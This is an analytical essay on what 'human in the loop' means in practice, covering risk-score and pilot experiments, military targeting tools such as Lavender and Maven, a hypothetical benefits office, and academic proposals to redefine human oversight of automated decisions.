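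Green and Chen's phrase "algorithm-in-the-loop" reverses the usual "human in the loop." It treats the decision as a human process with an algorithm added, so the test is whether people decide better with the algorithm than without it. A court that tested only the accuracy of the scores could miss both the uneven treatment of black defendants and the extra caution.

### From the laboratory to the cockpit

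The Mechanical Turk participants weren't judges or loan officers, and their answers didn't affect real defendants or borrowers. A judge has training and hears from lawyers on both sides, which could make her rely less on a risk score, but she may also rely on it more because she fears being blamed for releasing someone despite a high risk score.

The flight-planning experiments used professional pilots and realistic weather, but each pilot worked alone. In an actual flight, he could discuss the route with his co-pilot, a dispatcher and air traffic control. The pilots had also used the tool for only about three hours, including training. With longer use, a pilot might stop checking the proposals after seeing 500 good ones, or never trust the tool again after nearly flying into a storm. These questions matter in practice now that some airline dispatchers use AI software that searches weather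 and traffic data for routes faster than a person can, as Karen Kwon reported in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

Pilots can also change course later. One who chose the western route to San Antonio said he might have to modify it as the weather developed. The experiment ended once each pilot had chosen a route, so it can't show how many of the eight who chose the eastern route would have turned away from the storms in time.

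## Target recommendations: approving strikes from a list the software drew up

An officer who approves air strikes may see only the targets that software has put on her screen, whereas the airline pilots could always look at the whole weather map, whichever route the computer proposed. Armed forces call such software decision support, because it recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. The Israeli and American militaries both use it and insist that people make the final decision. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

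### From data to an approved strike

Suppose an army is looking for trucks that carry rockets. Its drones photograph 10,000 vehicles a day, and a model trained on pictures of known rocket trucks scores each vehicle. Two hundred vehicles score above a cut-off someone chose, and the 20 highest-scoring appear on an officer's screen.

| Step | What happens | What the officer sees | What is already missing |
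|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones photograph vehicles | Nothing yet | Vehicles under roofs or outside the search area |
| Scoring or matching | The model compares each vehicle with known rocket trucks | Nothing yet | Anything a photograph can't show, such as who is driving |
| Ranking | The software sorts the vehicles by score and applies the cut-off | Nothing yet | The 9,800 vehicles below the cut-off |
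| Presentation | The screen shows the top 20, perhaps with a suggested weapon for each | 20 vehicles, with pictures and scores | The other 180 above the cut-off, and alternatives to a strike, such as following a truck to its base |
| Human check | The officer approves or rejects each vehicle | Whatever she has time to open | Evidence that nobody linked to the vehicle's entry |
| Attack | A crew fires | Perhaps live video | Anything that changed after the last picture |

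By the time the officer makes her first decision, the software has set aside 9,980 of the 10,000 vehicles. Nobody could look at them all, and most are of no interest, but some would help her judge the 20 that remain. If half the vehicles just below the cut-off were obviously water tankers, she would have good reason to doubt the ones just above it.

She is in the loop because the crew doesn't fire until she approves. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, she is at level 3 if she chooses among the 20 vehicles and level 5 if she approves or rejects them one at a time. The level doesn't depend on who chose the cut-off.

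### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that they use two intelligence tools, Lavender and Habsora, which is Hebrew for "the Gospel" (IDF, 2024). The Gospel suggests buildings as targets, while Lavender deals with people. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the military has said that the Gospel "allows the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post, in a report also published by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from such systems.

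Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Fortune (2024) warned that it couldn't verify their claims, so what follows is allegation.

According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar characteristics in everyone else and rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit lists characteristics that such a system might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

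At first, the officers said, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90% were right about the person's link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

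The Israeli military rejects this account. In a response to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. The two sides differ on four main points:

| Point | +972's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people by how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references intelligence sources in "simply a database" |
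| What comes out | A list of people to kill | Updated information on operatives, but no list of people whom the army may attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person is a man | An analyst must independently verify that the target is lawful |
| Harm to civilians | In the early weeks, a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant | An individual assessment for each target |

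Both accounts of the human check could be true. The military describes what its directives require, and the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. A rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show how long they spent on it. The accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The recording supports the officers' description of the software, although he was talking about a system used in 2021 and the magazine doesn't report that he called it Lavender.

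Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the Israeli military hasn't given anyone independent access. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made this point in The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) and warned against jumping to conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

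### The cut-off and the 20-second check

If +972's sources are right, the person who set the cut-off had more influence than the officer who checked the names. B. said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. The total changed constantly because it depended "on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the bar was low, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

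Lowering the cut-off also makes the 90% figure less reliable, because the staff who checked the sample could measure accuracy only at the settings in use at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above a high cut-off and 10% of them are mistakes. Lowering the cut-off then adds 17,000 people, of whom 30% are mistakes. The list now contains 7,100 mistakes among 37,000 people, or 19%. An officer who still assumed the list was 90% accurate would be wrong, and she could not see the change on her screen.

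A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers, whom he didn't consider militants. The software would then treat similar communication patterns in other people as suspicious. The developers' choice of data therefore partly determined who counted as a militant before any officer saw a name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says there was no sign of a process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

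Checking that the target was a man could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man it had marked by mistake. According to B., the most common error was marking the wrong man because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

Spending only 20 seconds on each name saved a great deal of time. At that rate, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At an hour each, it would take over 18 years. One of the officers who defended the practice said that a junior militant wasn't worth the time, and that the army had to accept the errors.

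### Maven and the Agent Network

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, about ten times what was possible before.

A Maven user works through the steps on a single map:

1. The system combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. The American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
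2. Image-recognition models find possible targets and put a yellow box around each.
3. Analysts review the labels and confirm or correct them.
4. A user selects a target. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

Here a person can intervene at several points and look at the picture inside the yellow box, which is a much better basis for a decision than a name with a score. The output of Maven's newer language models is harder to check. A former Maven official said they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An analyst can judge one photograph of a launcher in a few seconds, but to verify a sentence about a pattern in 5,000 photographs, she would have to repeat much of the model's analysis.

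The published figures are about speed and staffing. In one series of exercises, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000. The assessment that CSIS quotes gives no error rate. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth's claim that the system can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. Whitworth led the agency that produced Maven's image-recognition models. If 20 people did nothing but check recommendations at that rate, they could spend 72 seconds on each. If they worked around the clock to check 1,000 a day, they would have about 29 minutes for each. The public doesn't know how many people checked the targets in Iran, or how many of those targets came from lists that planners had prepared before the war.

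People may also drop out of earlier steps. According to a version of the same article on SoylentNews, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". If it did, the officer who approves a strike may be the first person to look at some of the information behind it.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* repeats the usual assurance that the software doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

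The announcement promises rigorous testing but omits most of what a reader would need to assess Stanley's promise. It doesn't specify how many options a commander will see, what happens to the ones the agents discard, or whether the commander can open the evidence behind each option. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that "human-supervised" agents would support "predictive targeting", but it didn't define either term.

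Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quoted a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said there was great enthusiasm for agents across the department. The official thought that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### Why "select and attack" leaves out the makers of the list

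The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. By that definition, neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon, as long as a person approves each target. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) accordingly puts such tools in a separate class of "nonweaponized" AI.

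Critics argue that this approach covers only the end of the process. By +972's account, software reduced a population of 2.3 million to 37,000 possible targets, about one person in 62, and the officers then removed the women. The software and the people who configured it had done nearly all the selecting, in the ordinary sense of the word. But under the definition, the officer's approval counts as human intervention, so the tool's makers are outside the loop because they don't approve strikes and what they build isn't a weapon.

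Companies can use the same distinction. According to *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian news report from tportal, Palantir says that its software doesn't make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This can be true even if the company's engineers decide which kinds of vehicle the software detects and how it ranks the weapons.

A wider definition of autonomous weapons might not help much. CSIS proposes counting some targeting software as an autonomous weapon, but only if no human intervenes further, so the definition would still exclude a system that waits for a human to spend 20 seconds approving a target.

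There are good reasons for a narrow definition, though. A treaty that banned or restricted every tool that helps to select targets would have to cover maps, databases and perhaps spreadsheets. The laws of war already bind a commander whether or not software recommended the attack. Omand's argument also supports a narrow definition. He said that people set the rules of engagement, so if things go wrong, it is because people have the wrong rules and not because the machines are malfunctioning.

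However, Omand's point also supports the critics. If the important human decisions are about rules, cut-offs and training data, an inquiry that interviews only the officer who approved the strike will miss them. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and attacking targets and AI that controls it. A list with a movable cut-off is hard to classify this way, because it supports an officer who has time to question it but largely controls the outcome if she approves whatever appears.

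### The case for recommendation tools

People also leave out much when they draw up lists by hand. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. A satellite company estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to view one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. So an officer without software also chooses from a narrow set of targets, and which ones she sees may depend on which video someone happened to watch.

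Software might also make fewer mistakes than people under stress. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". B., though critical of much of the bombing, trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Neither side has published the error rate of analysts working without Lavender, so its 10% error rate, which sounds terrible, can't be fairly compared with theirs.

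Officers can reject a target the software recommends, move another up the list or ask for more. Global Security Review argues that American targeting remains a command process, in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". More automation could also help officers reject targets. According to NDTV's report on the 2026 targeting doctrine, several targeting experts hope that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

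These benefits depend partly on how many more strikes the software makes possible. The number of wrongly chosen targets is

$$W = N \times e$$

where *N* is the number of strikes and *e* is the share aimed at the wrong target. If software halves *e* from 20% to 10% but raises *N* from 100 to 1,000, the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 100. Each strike is more accurate, but five times as many go wrong.

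Commanders can use the time that software saves to think longer or to make more decisions. Suppose a staff needs four hours to prepare options and the commander must decide within five, which leaves her an hour to think. If software prepares the same options in seconds, she could think for nearly five hours, which would be a large gain for human judgment. Or she could make five decisions in that time, each with an hour's thought as before. B. said that his superiors "really shouted" for more targets, and under that kind of pressure most of the saved time would probably go into more strikes.

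### Four facts about a check

An officer's approval may be a careful judgment or a formality. Four facts would help an investigator to tell which:

| Fact | Lavender, according to +972's sources | Maven, according to public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | About 20 seconds | Unknown |
| Evidence independent of the recommendation | A check on whether the target was a man | Users can open several kinds of imagery and other data |
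| Share of recommendations rejected | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to add options | Officers could lower the cut-off and add names to a tracking system | Users can choose among weapons; how often they add targets is unknown |

Reviewers need enough time for the judgment they have to make. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank in open desert, but it isn't enough to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

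**Independent evidence** usually matters more than extra minutes. An officer who spends ten minutes rereading the phone records that produced a high score will probably reach the same conclusion as the software. A recorded conversation that the model never used could change her mind. The share of approved targets that are still wrong after a check is

$$S = \frac{e\,(1-c)}{e\,(1-c) + (1-e)(1-b)}$$

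where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the check catches, and *b* is the share of correct recommendations that it rejects by mistake. Start with 10% wrong. If a fifth of the people marked by mistake are women, a check that only removes women leaves 8.2% wrong. A check against independent evidence that catches 80% of the mistakes, and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct targets, leaves 2.3%.

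Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This could make independent evidence easier to find, because an officer can now reach everything from one screen, or harder, because a second opinion may come from the same data and models.

The rejection rate is as ambiguous here as it was for people who review AI agents in business, unless testers insert false targets in an exercise and count how many the officer rejects. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that current tests of AI models don't adequately examine how people use AI under stress and time pressure in a military hierarchy, or whether they rely on it too much or anchor on its suggestions, as some of the airline pilots seem to have done.

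An officer who can add options can include ones the software missed, such as not striking at all. But this power doesn't guarantee that she thinks about each case. One of +972's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him then, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision that nobody senior had made.

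Investigators can establish these facts only if the armed forces record them. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A platform on which officers select targets and order strikes from one screen could log how long each officer looked, which evidence they opened and what they changed.

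## Proposals to repair the vocabulary: roles, causes and computation

Logs can record how long an officer looked at a target, but investigators also need words for what she was supposed to do. Several researchers have tried to define the loop terms more precisely or replace them, and three of their proposals are detailed enough to apply to an example.

Suppose a government office handles claims for a housing benefit. Software scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how well it meets the rules. If a claim scores 40 or more, the software pays it without human review. If it scores less, the software drafts a refusal letter, which goes out only if a clerk approves it. She reads about 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her about two minutes and 15 seconds for each. If she rejects a draft, the claim joins a queue for a caseworker. Every Friday a supervisor reads 50 of the letters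 already sent that week. The official who chose the threshold of 40 last year has never seen a claim.

In the usual terms, the clerk is in the loop for refusals, and nobody is for payments. The supervisor is out of the loop for the letters she reads. None of the terms clearly fits the official.

### Nine reasons to want a person there

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, start from how lawmakers already think and define a human in the loop as someone who takes part in one particular decision that also involves an algorithm. This covers a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool, a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through, and a commander who declines a recommended target. It also covers many people others would place on the loop. The person doesn't have to achieve anything, so the clerk meets the definition even if she approves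 every letter unread.

Crootof and colleagues set out this definition and then argue that it is misleading. People choose a system's training data, decide what question it answers, act on its results and review them afterwards, but the definition directs attention to whoever is present at one decision. Whether someone counts as in the loop also depends on how the task is described. They give the example of a lift, taken from the legal scholar Meg Jones. If the task is to move the lift between floors, nobody is in the loop, because lifts no longer have operators. If the task includes calling the lift and choosing a floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions.

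The benefits office has the same problem. The clerk is in the loop if the task is to issue a refusal, but if the task is to sort claims into those the office pays and those it may refuse, the software does it alone.

A narrow description of automated decisions can weaken a law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and critics cited by Crootof and colleagues think that word leaves a large loophole. If a person takes the last step, the article may not cover the automated steps before it, even if those steps largely determined the outcome.

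A second mistake is to add a person wherever a machine is weak, on the assumption that the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are good at repetitive work and people are good at judging context, but combining them can create new weaknesses. American regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's driving software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. People are better than software at dealing with strange objects in the road, but they need more time than that to react.

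Giving people more control can also go wrong. The captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* distrusted a new navigation system that had proved unreliable, so he used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

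A case from Michigan shows why lawmakers still turn to human reviewers. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to look for fraud, which sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the figures don't show exactly how much the reviewers helped. To settle a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

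Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people, software and organisation, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Lawmakers should begin by stating what the person is for. The article lists nine possible roles:

| Role | Purpose | The clerk's version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | She notices that the software counted a loan as income |
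| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She halts the letters when every draft gives the same wrong reason |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable or open to challenge | She explains a refusal to the claimant |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | She reads the claimant's own account |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility | She signs the letter and answers for it |
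| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The minister can say that a person checks every refusal |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The office can refuse only 200 claims a day |
| Warm body | Protect a human job | She keeps her post |
| Interface | Help people use the system | She puts the letter's jargon into plain words |

Several of these roles compete for the clerk's time. If she must telephone claimants to explain their refusals, she has less time to look for errors. If the office makes her work twice as fast to clear a backlog, she provides half as much friction. Protecting her job could harm claimants if she makes more mistakes than she corrects.

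The accountability role is fair only if the clerk has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. Otherwise she may become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She would absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, protecting the software and the people who designed and bought it.

A law that named the clerk's role would let an inspector test whether she fulfils it. The inspector could plant errors if her role is to correct them, or interview claimants if it is to protect their dignity. But naming one of the nine roles wouldn't establish whether a letter has to wait for her approval, because a clerk with only a veto could fill most of them. The roles also describe someone involved in individual decisions, so they leave out the official, even though Crootof and colleagues insist that such people matter.

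### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by cause and effect. For a decision process *P*, a person is:

- **in the loop** if *P* can't produce an effective decision without her contribution
- **on the loop** if *P* produces decisions by default, but she can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision, or to change *P* itself.

They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The clerk is a gate because no refusal goes out without her. She would still be a gate if she approved the letters without reading them, since the definition depends on whether the process requires her, not on how well she works. A colleague who could pull letters out of the evening post would be a switch.

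This separates an approval step from a veto, which the European guidelines of 2019 did not. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to a veto changes the kind of role the human has. In Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, that change looks like one small step among nine, from level 5 to level 6.

The answer still depends on where someone draws the boundaries of *P*, as it did with the lift. If *P* is the handling of all claims, neither definition strictly fits the clerk, because payments go out without her and refusals don't. Treating payments and refusals as two processes solves this. Baum and Laux do the same with a self-driving car, whose driver may have to confirm each lane change but can only override the choice of route.

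A switch can work at three different times:

| Form | When the person acts | What she can change | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Before a decision takes effect | That decision | A colleague pulls a letter from the post |
| Asynchronous | After decisions have taken effect | Later decisions | The supervisor finds a pattern of errors on Friday and has the software corrected |
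| Anticipatory | Before the system runs | The limits within which it will decide | The official sets the threshold |

The asynchronous form uses "on the loop" more loosely than the military does, because the supervisor can't stop any of the letters she reads. Her sample also limits what she can correct. If ten of the week's 1,000 letters contain the same error, a random sample of 50 will miss all ten about 60% of the time.

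The anticipatory form is the most useful addition because it gives the official a place. Baum and Laux require that she set the limit for this particular office while the software is in service, and that somebody be able to look at the results and revise it. An official who reviews the limit every quarter is therefore on the loop. If the supplier fixed it at 40 in the code and nobody can revisit it, the choice is ordinary design and nobody is on the loop in this sense, even though the same claimants receive refusals.

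Baum and Laux add a second question, which is whether the person forms her judgment independently of the machine or through it. Their test is whether she could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by other means. They give an example of each combination:

| | Independent judgment | Judgment that the machine shapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | A judge weighs a risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon operates with computer images laid over what she sees |
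| **Switch** | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots | A doctor who oversees an intensive-care alarm system has learned to see danger as the system does |

The clerk could belong in either column. In her first week she may read each claim and compare it with the rules. After two years of reading drafts that begin with the software's reason for refusal, she may see mainly that reason when she looks at a claim. She is then a poor check on the software, because she learned from it what a bad claim looks like.

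The judge is a doubtful example of independent judgment, because Green and Chen's experiments, one of which Baum and Laux cite, found that a risk score changes how people weigh a case. The airline pilots who accepted the route between two storms could also have reached a different judgment by themselves, so being able in principle to judge independently is weak evidence that someone did. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and that measuring it will take experiments.

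### Laws that ask for a gate

Baum and Laux also claim that, in law, human oversight always belongs to the switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. In that role, she isn't a necessary part of each decision. A clerk who has to click "approve" is a necessary part, but the click alone doesn't make her an overseer.

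They use this to compare two European laws. On their reading, Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, requires a gate, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires a well-prepared switch. They conclude that Article 14 may protect people better, because a company can satisfy the wording of Article 22 with a person who approves everything.

The weak point is that Article 14's oversight requirements also include a gate, the two people who must confirm every remote biometric identification. Michigan promised another gate, a person involved in every finding of fraud to catch the software's mistakes.

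Baum and Laux have a partial answer. They allow one person to hold both roles, and they say they aren't trying to explain the AI Act's own terms. They could also say that a person who must act is making the decision rather than overseeing it. That works for a doctor, because only certain professionals may prescribe medicines. Software can recommend a drug, but a doctor has to prescribe it, and she is plainly practising medicine when she does. It works less well for the two people who confirm a face match, because their whole task is to check the machine.

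Some laws don't specify whether a person must approve each decision or only be able to change it afterwards. Crootof and colleagues describe a Colorado law that requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects. The reviewers need training and the authority to alter a decision, but the wording would fit either arrangement.

The claim is therefore better as advice than as a description of the law. It gives the benefits office a reason not to count 200 approvals a day as oversight. But the office could misuse it by abolishing the clerk's job, keeping the Friday audit and claiming to have moved to the stronger form. Baum and Laux compare a good switch with a careless gate, and the Friday audit isn't obviously a good switch.

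They recommend adding people at other levels when one person has to be both gate and overseer. One could study patterns across many decisions, and another could check compliance with the law. They also suggest that the software show the person doing both jobs where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The supervisor's audit could be one of these extra levels if the supervisor had the authority to stop the software.

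### The person as an oracle

The clerk's approval is necessary, but that doesn't show how much she can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using computability theory, which studies what a step-by-step procedure can work out. Mathematicians sometimes imagine an "oracle", an outside source that instantly answers any question the procedure sends it. Chiodo and colleagues replace the oracle with a person. Unlike an oracle, this person may be wrong, and may respond to any question by stopping the machine.

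Let *x* be a claim, *g* the software's calculation, *h*(*q*) the person's answer to a question *q*, and *y* the result. There are three main arrangements:

- **Total function:** $y = g(x)$. The software works out the result by itself for every claim. The person can stop it but can't change *y*. Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring".
- **Many-one reduction:** $y = h(g(x))$. The software does its work, asks one question and stops, and the person's answer is the result. They call this "endpoint action".
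- **Turing reduction:** the software asks $q_1 = g_1(x)$, then $q_2 = g_2(x, h(q_1))$, and so on. Each answer can affect what it asks next, and there is no fixed limit on the number of questions. They call this "involved interaction".

The paper's example is a route planner for drivers. If the planner offers one route to accept or reject, the arrangement is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the arrangement is endpoint action. If the driver and the software work out the destination, the timing and the stops together, the arrangement is involved interaction.

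A question counts only if different answers can lead to different sets of results, and stopping the machine doesn't count as a result. The clerk's approval is trivial monitoring because the software has already written the only letter it can send, and her "no" just stops the software. If a programmer changed the reject button so that it paid the claim, her answer would choose between two results, and her role would become endpoint action even though her screen stayed the same. Baum and Laux would call her a gate for refusals in both cases.

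In an involved version, she might have to decide whether a £600 deposit was a loan, then whether two adults at the address share their income, and then whether to wait for a missing payslip. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this arrangement. Each question the software puts to her shows her something about what it is doing, so she deals with several small black boxes instead of one large one. She can also tell the software to disregard a piece of information.

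The mathematics doesn't account for how long people take, although Chiodo and colleagues recognise that people don't work like abstract oracles. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes. In principle, a designer could turn the questions into endpoint action by replacing them with a single choice from a list of that length. At ten seconds a question, the clerk would need three minutes and 20 seconds per claim, which would cut output from 200 claims a day to 135. Reading the list at one second per line would take 12 days.

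Their preference for more interaction rests on argument rather than experiment. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because pilots with the automatic version had something like involved interaction and four out of ten still chose the poor route.

Chiodo and colleagues pair the three arrangements with five types of failure. The types come from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they compared with published research. They apply them to a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while an Uber employee sat at the wheel:

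| Type of failure | The Uber crash | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software couldn't recognise a pedestrian who was jaywalking | The software counts a loan as income |
| Process and workflow | The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact | The clerk has two minutes and 15 seconds per draft |
| Interface between person and machine | The car let the driver look at something other than the road | The screen hides the claimant's own letter |
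| Person | The driver looked down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone | The clerk stops reading the drafts after lunch |
| Outside circumstances | The law didn't hold the company accountable | A minister has promised to cut spending on benefits |

The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then misclassified the person for the next 4.1 seconds. The employee bore the criminal and civil liability. Asking only whether a human had been in the loop would have revealed very little about why the pedestrian died.

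More questions can make blame harder to assign. If the clerk gives a single approval, an investigator can see what she did. If she gives 20 answers and the software combines them, it may be impossible to tell which one led to a wrongful refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility "unavoidable". They suggest learning from British cases on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had breathed in asbestos at several firms and couldn't prove whose had made them ill, so the courts divided liability by each firm's share of the exposure.

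"Unavoidable" may be too strong for the benefits office. If the office kept a record of the clerk's answers, it could change one, rerun the software and see whether the result changed. This would work as long as the new answer didn't lead to questions she had never seen.

Chiodo and colleagues also think trivial monitoring doesn't meet the standards of Article 22 or Article 14. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. This narrows the loophole that Crootof and colleagues described that March. An office that relied on its clerk's approval might now have to defend the software's score as well.

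The scheme has a serious gap, because it puts the clerk and the Uber driver in the same category. Both could only stop what the machine was doing, but the letters wait if the clerk looks away, whereas the car kept going when the driver did. Chiodo and colleagues treat an approval and an unprompted intervention as the same kind of input to the calculation, though they accept that the difference matters for safety.

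### "AI in the loop" and longer loops

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that many systems described as having a "human in the loop" really have an AI in a human's loop. They distinguish the two by who controls the decision. A video site has a human in the loop because the software chooses what to show and people only correct it. When software warns a doctor that steroids may be unsuitable for her diabetic patient, the AI is in the loop, because she still chooses the treatment and could do her job without the software. Green and Chen's "algorithm-in-the-loop" rests on a similar idea.

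The change affects how people test a system. Testing its accuracy may be enough for the video site. For the doctor's software, Natarajan and colleagues would test whether the warnings are correct and also whether patients do better when she has it.

Their classification is harder to apply to the benefits office. Clerks decided claims long before the software arrived, which suggests AI in the loop. But the software now drafts the decision and a person confirms it. Natarajan and colleagues classify that arrangement as human in the loop in their example of fraud detection.

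The new phrase can also change the meaning of the old one. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes a planning system as "AI in the loop" because the human expert remains the main actor. It defines "human in the loop" as AI that works by itself and passes exceptions or doubtful cases to a person. A council that read this definition would expect most decisions to go ahead without a person seeing them, while one that used Singapore's definition would expect every decision to wait for a person.

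Other writers apply the loop more broadly. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines "human in the loop" as a set of oversight mechanisms that may operate at any stage of a system's life, including data collection, model design, training, evaluation and use. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, keeps humans in or on the loop of an individual system and also places organisations, "ecosystems" of connected systems and society in the loop.

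Xu's larger loops include the official, the engineers who trained the software and the parliament that wrote the benefit rules. But if all of them are "in the loop", a claimant can no longer tell from the phrase whether a person has to approve the refusal of her claim. The larger loops are more useful for listing where to look for decisions than for describing any one decision.

### The case for the old words

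The old terms are short, and many people already know roughly what they mean. A claimants' adviser can learn the difference between "in" and "on" in a minute, and will probably never need to know what a many-one reduction is. New terms also take years to spread, and if only specialists adopt them, readers will have two vocabularies to reconcile.

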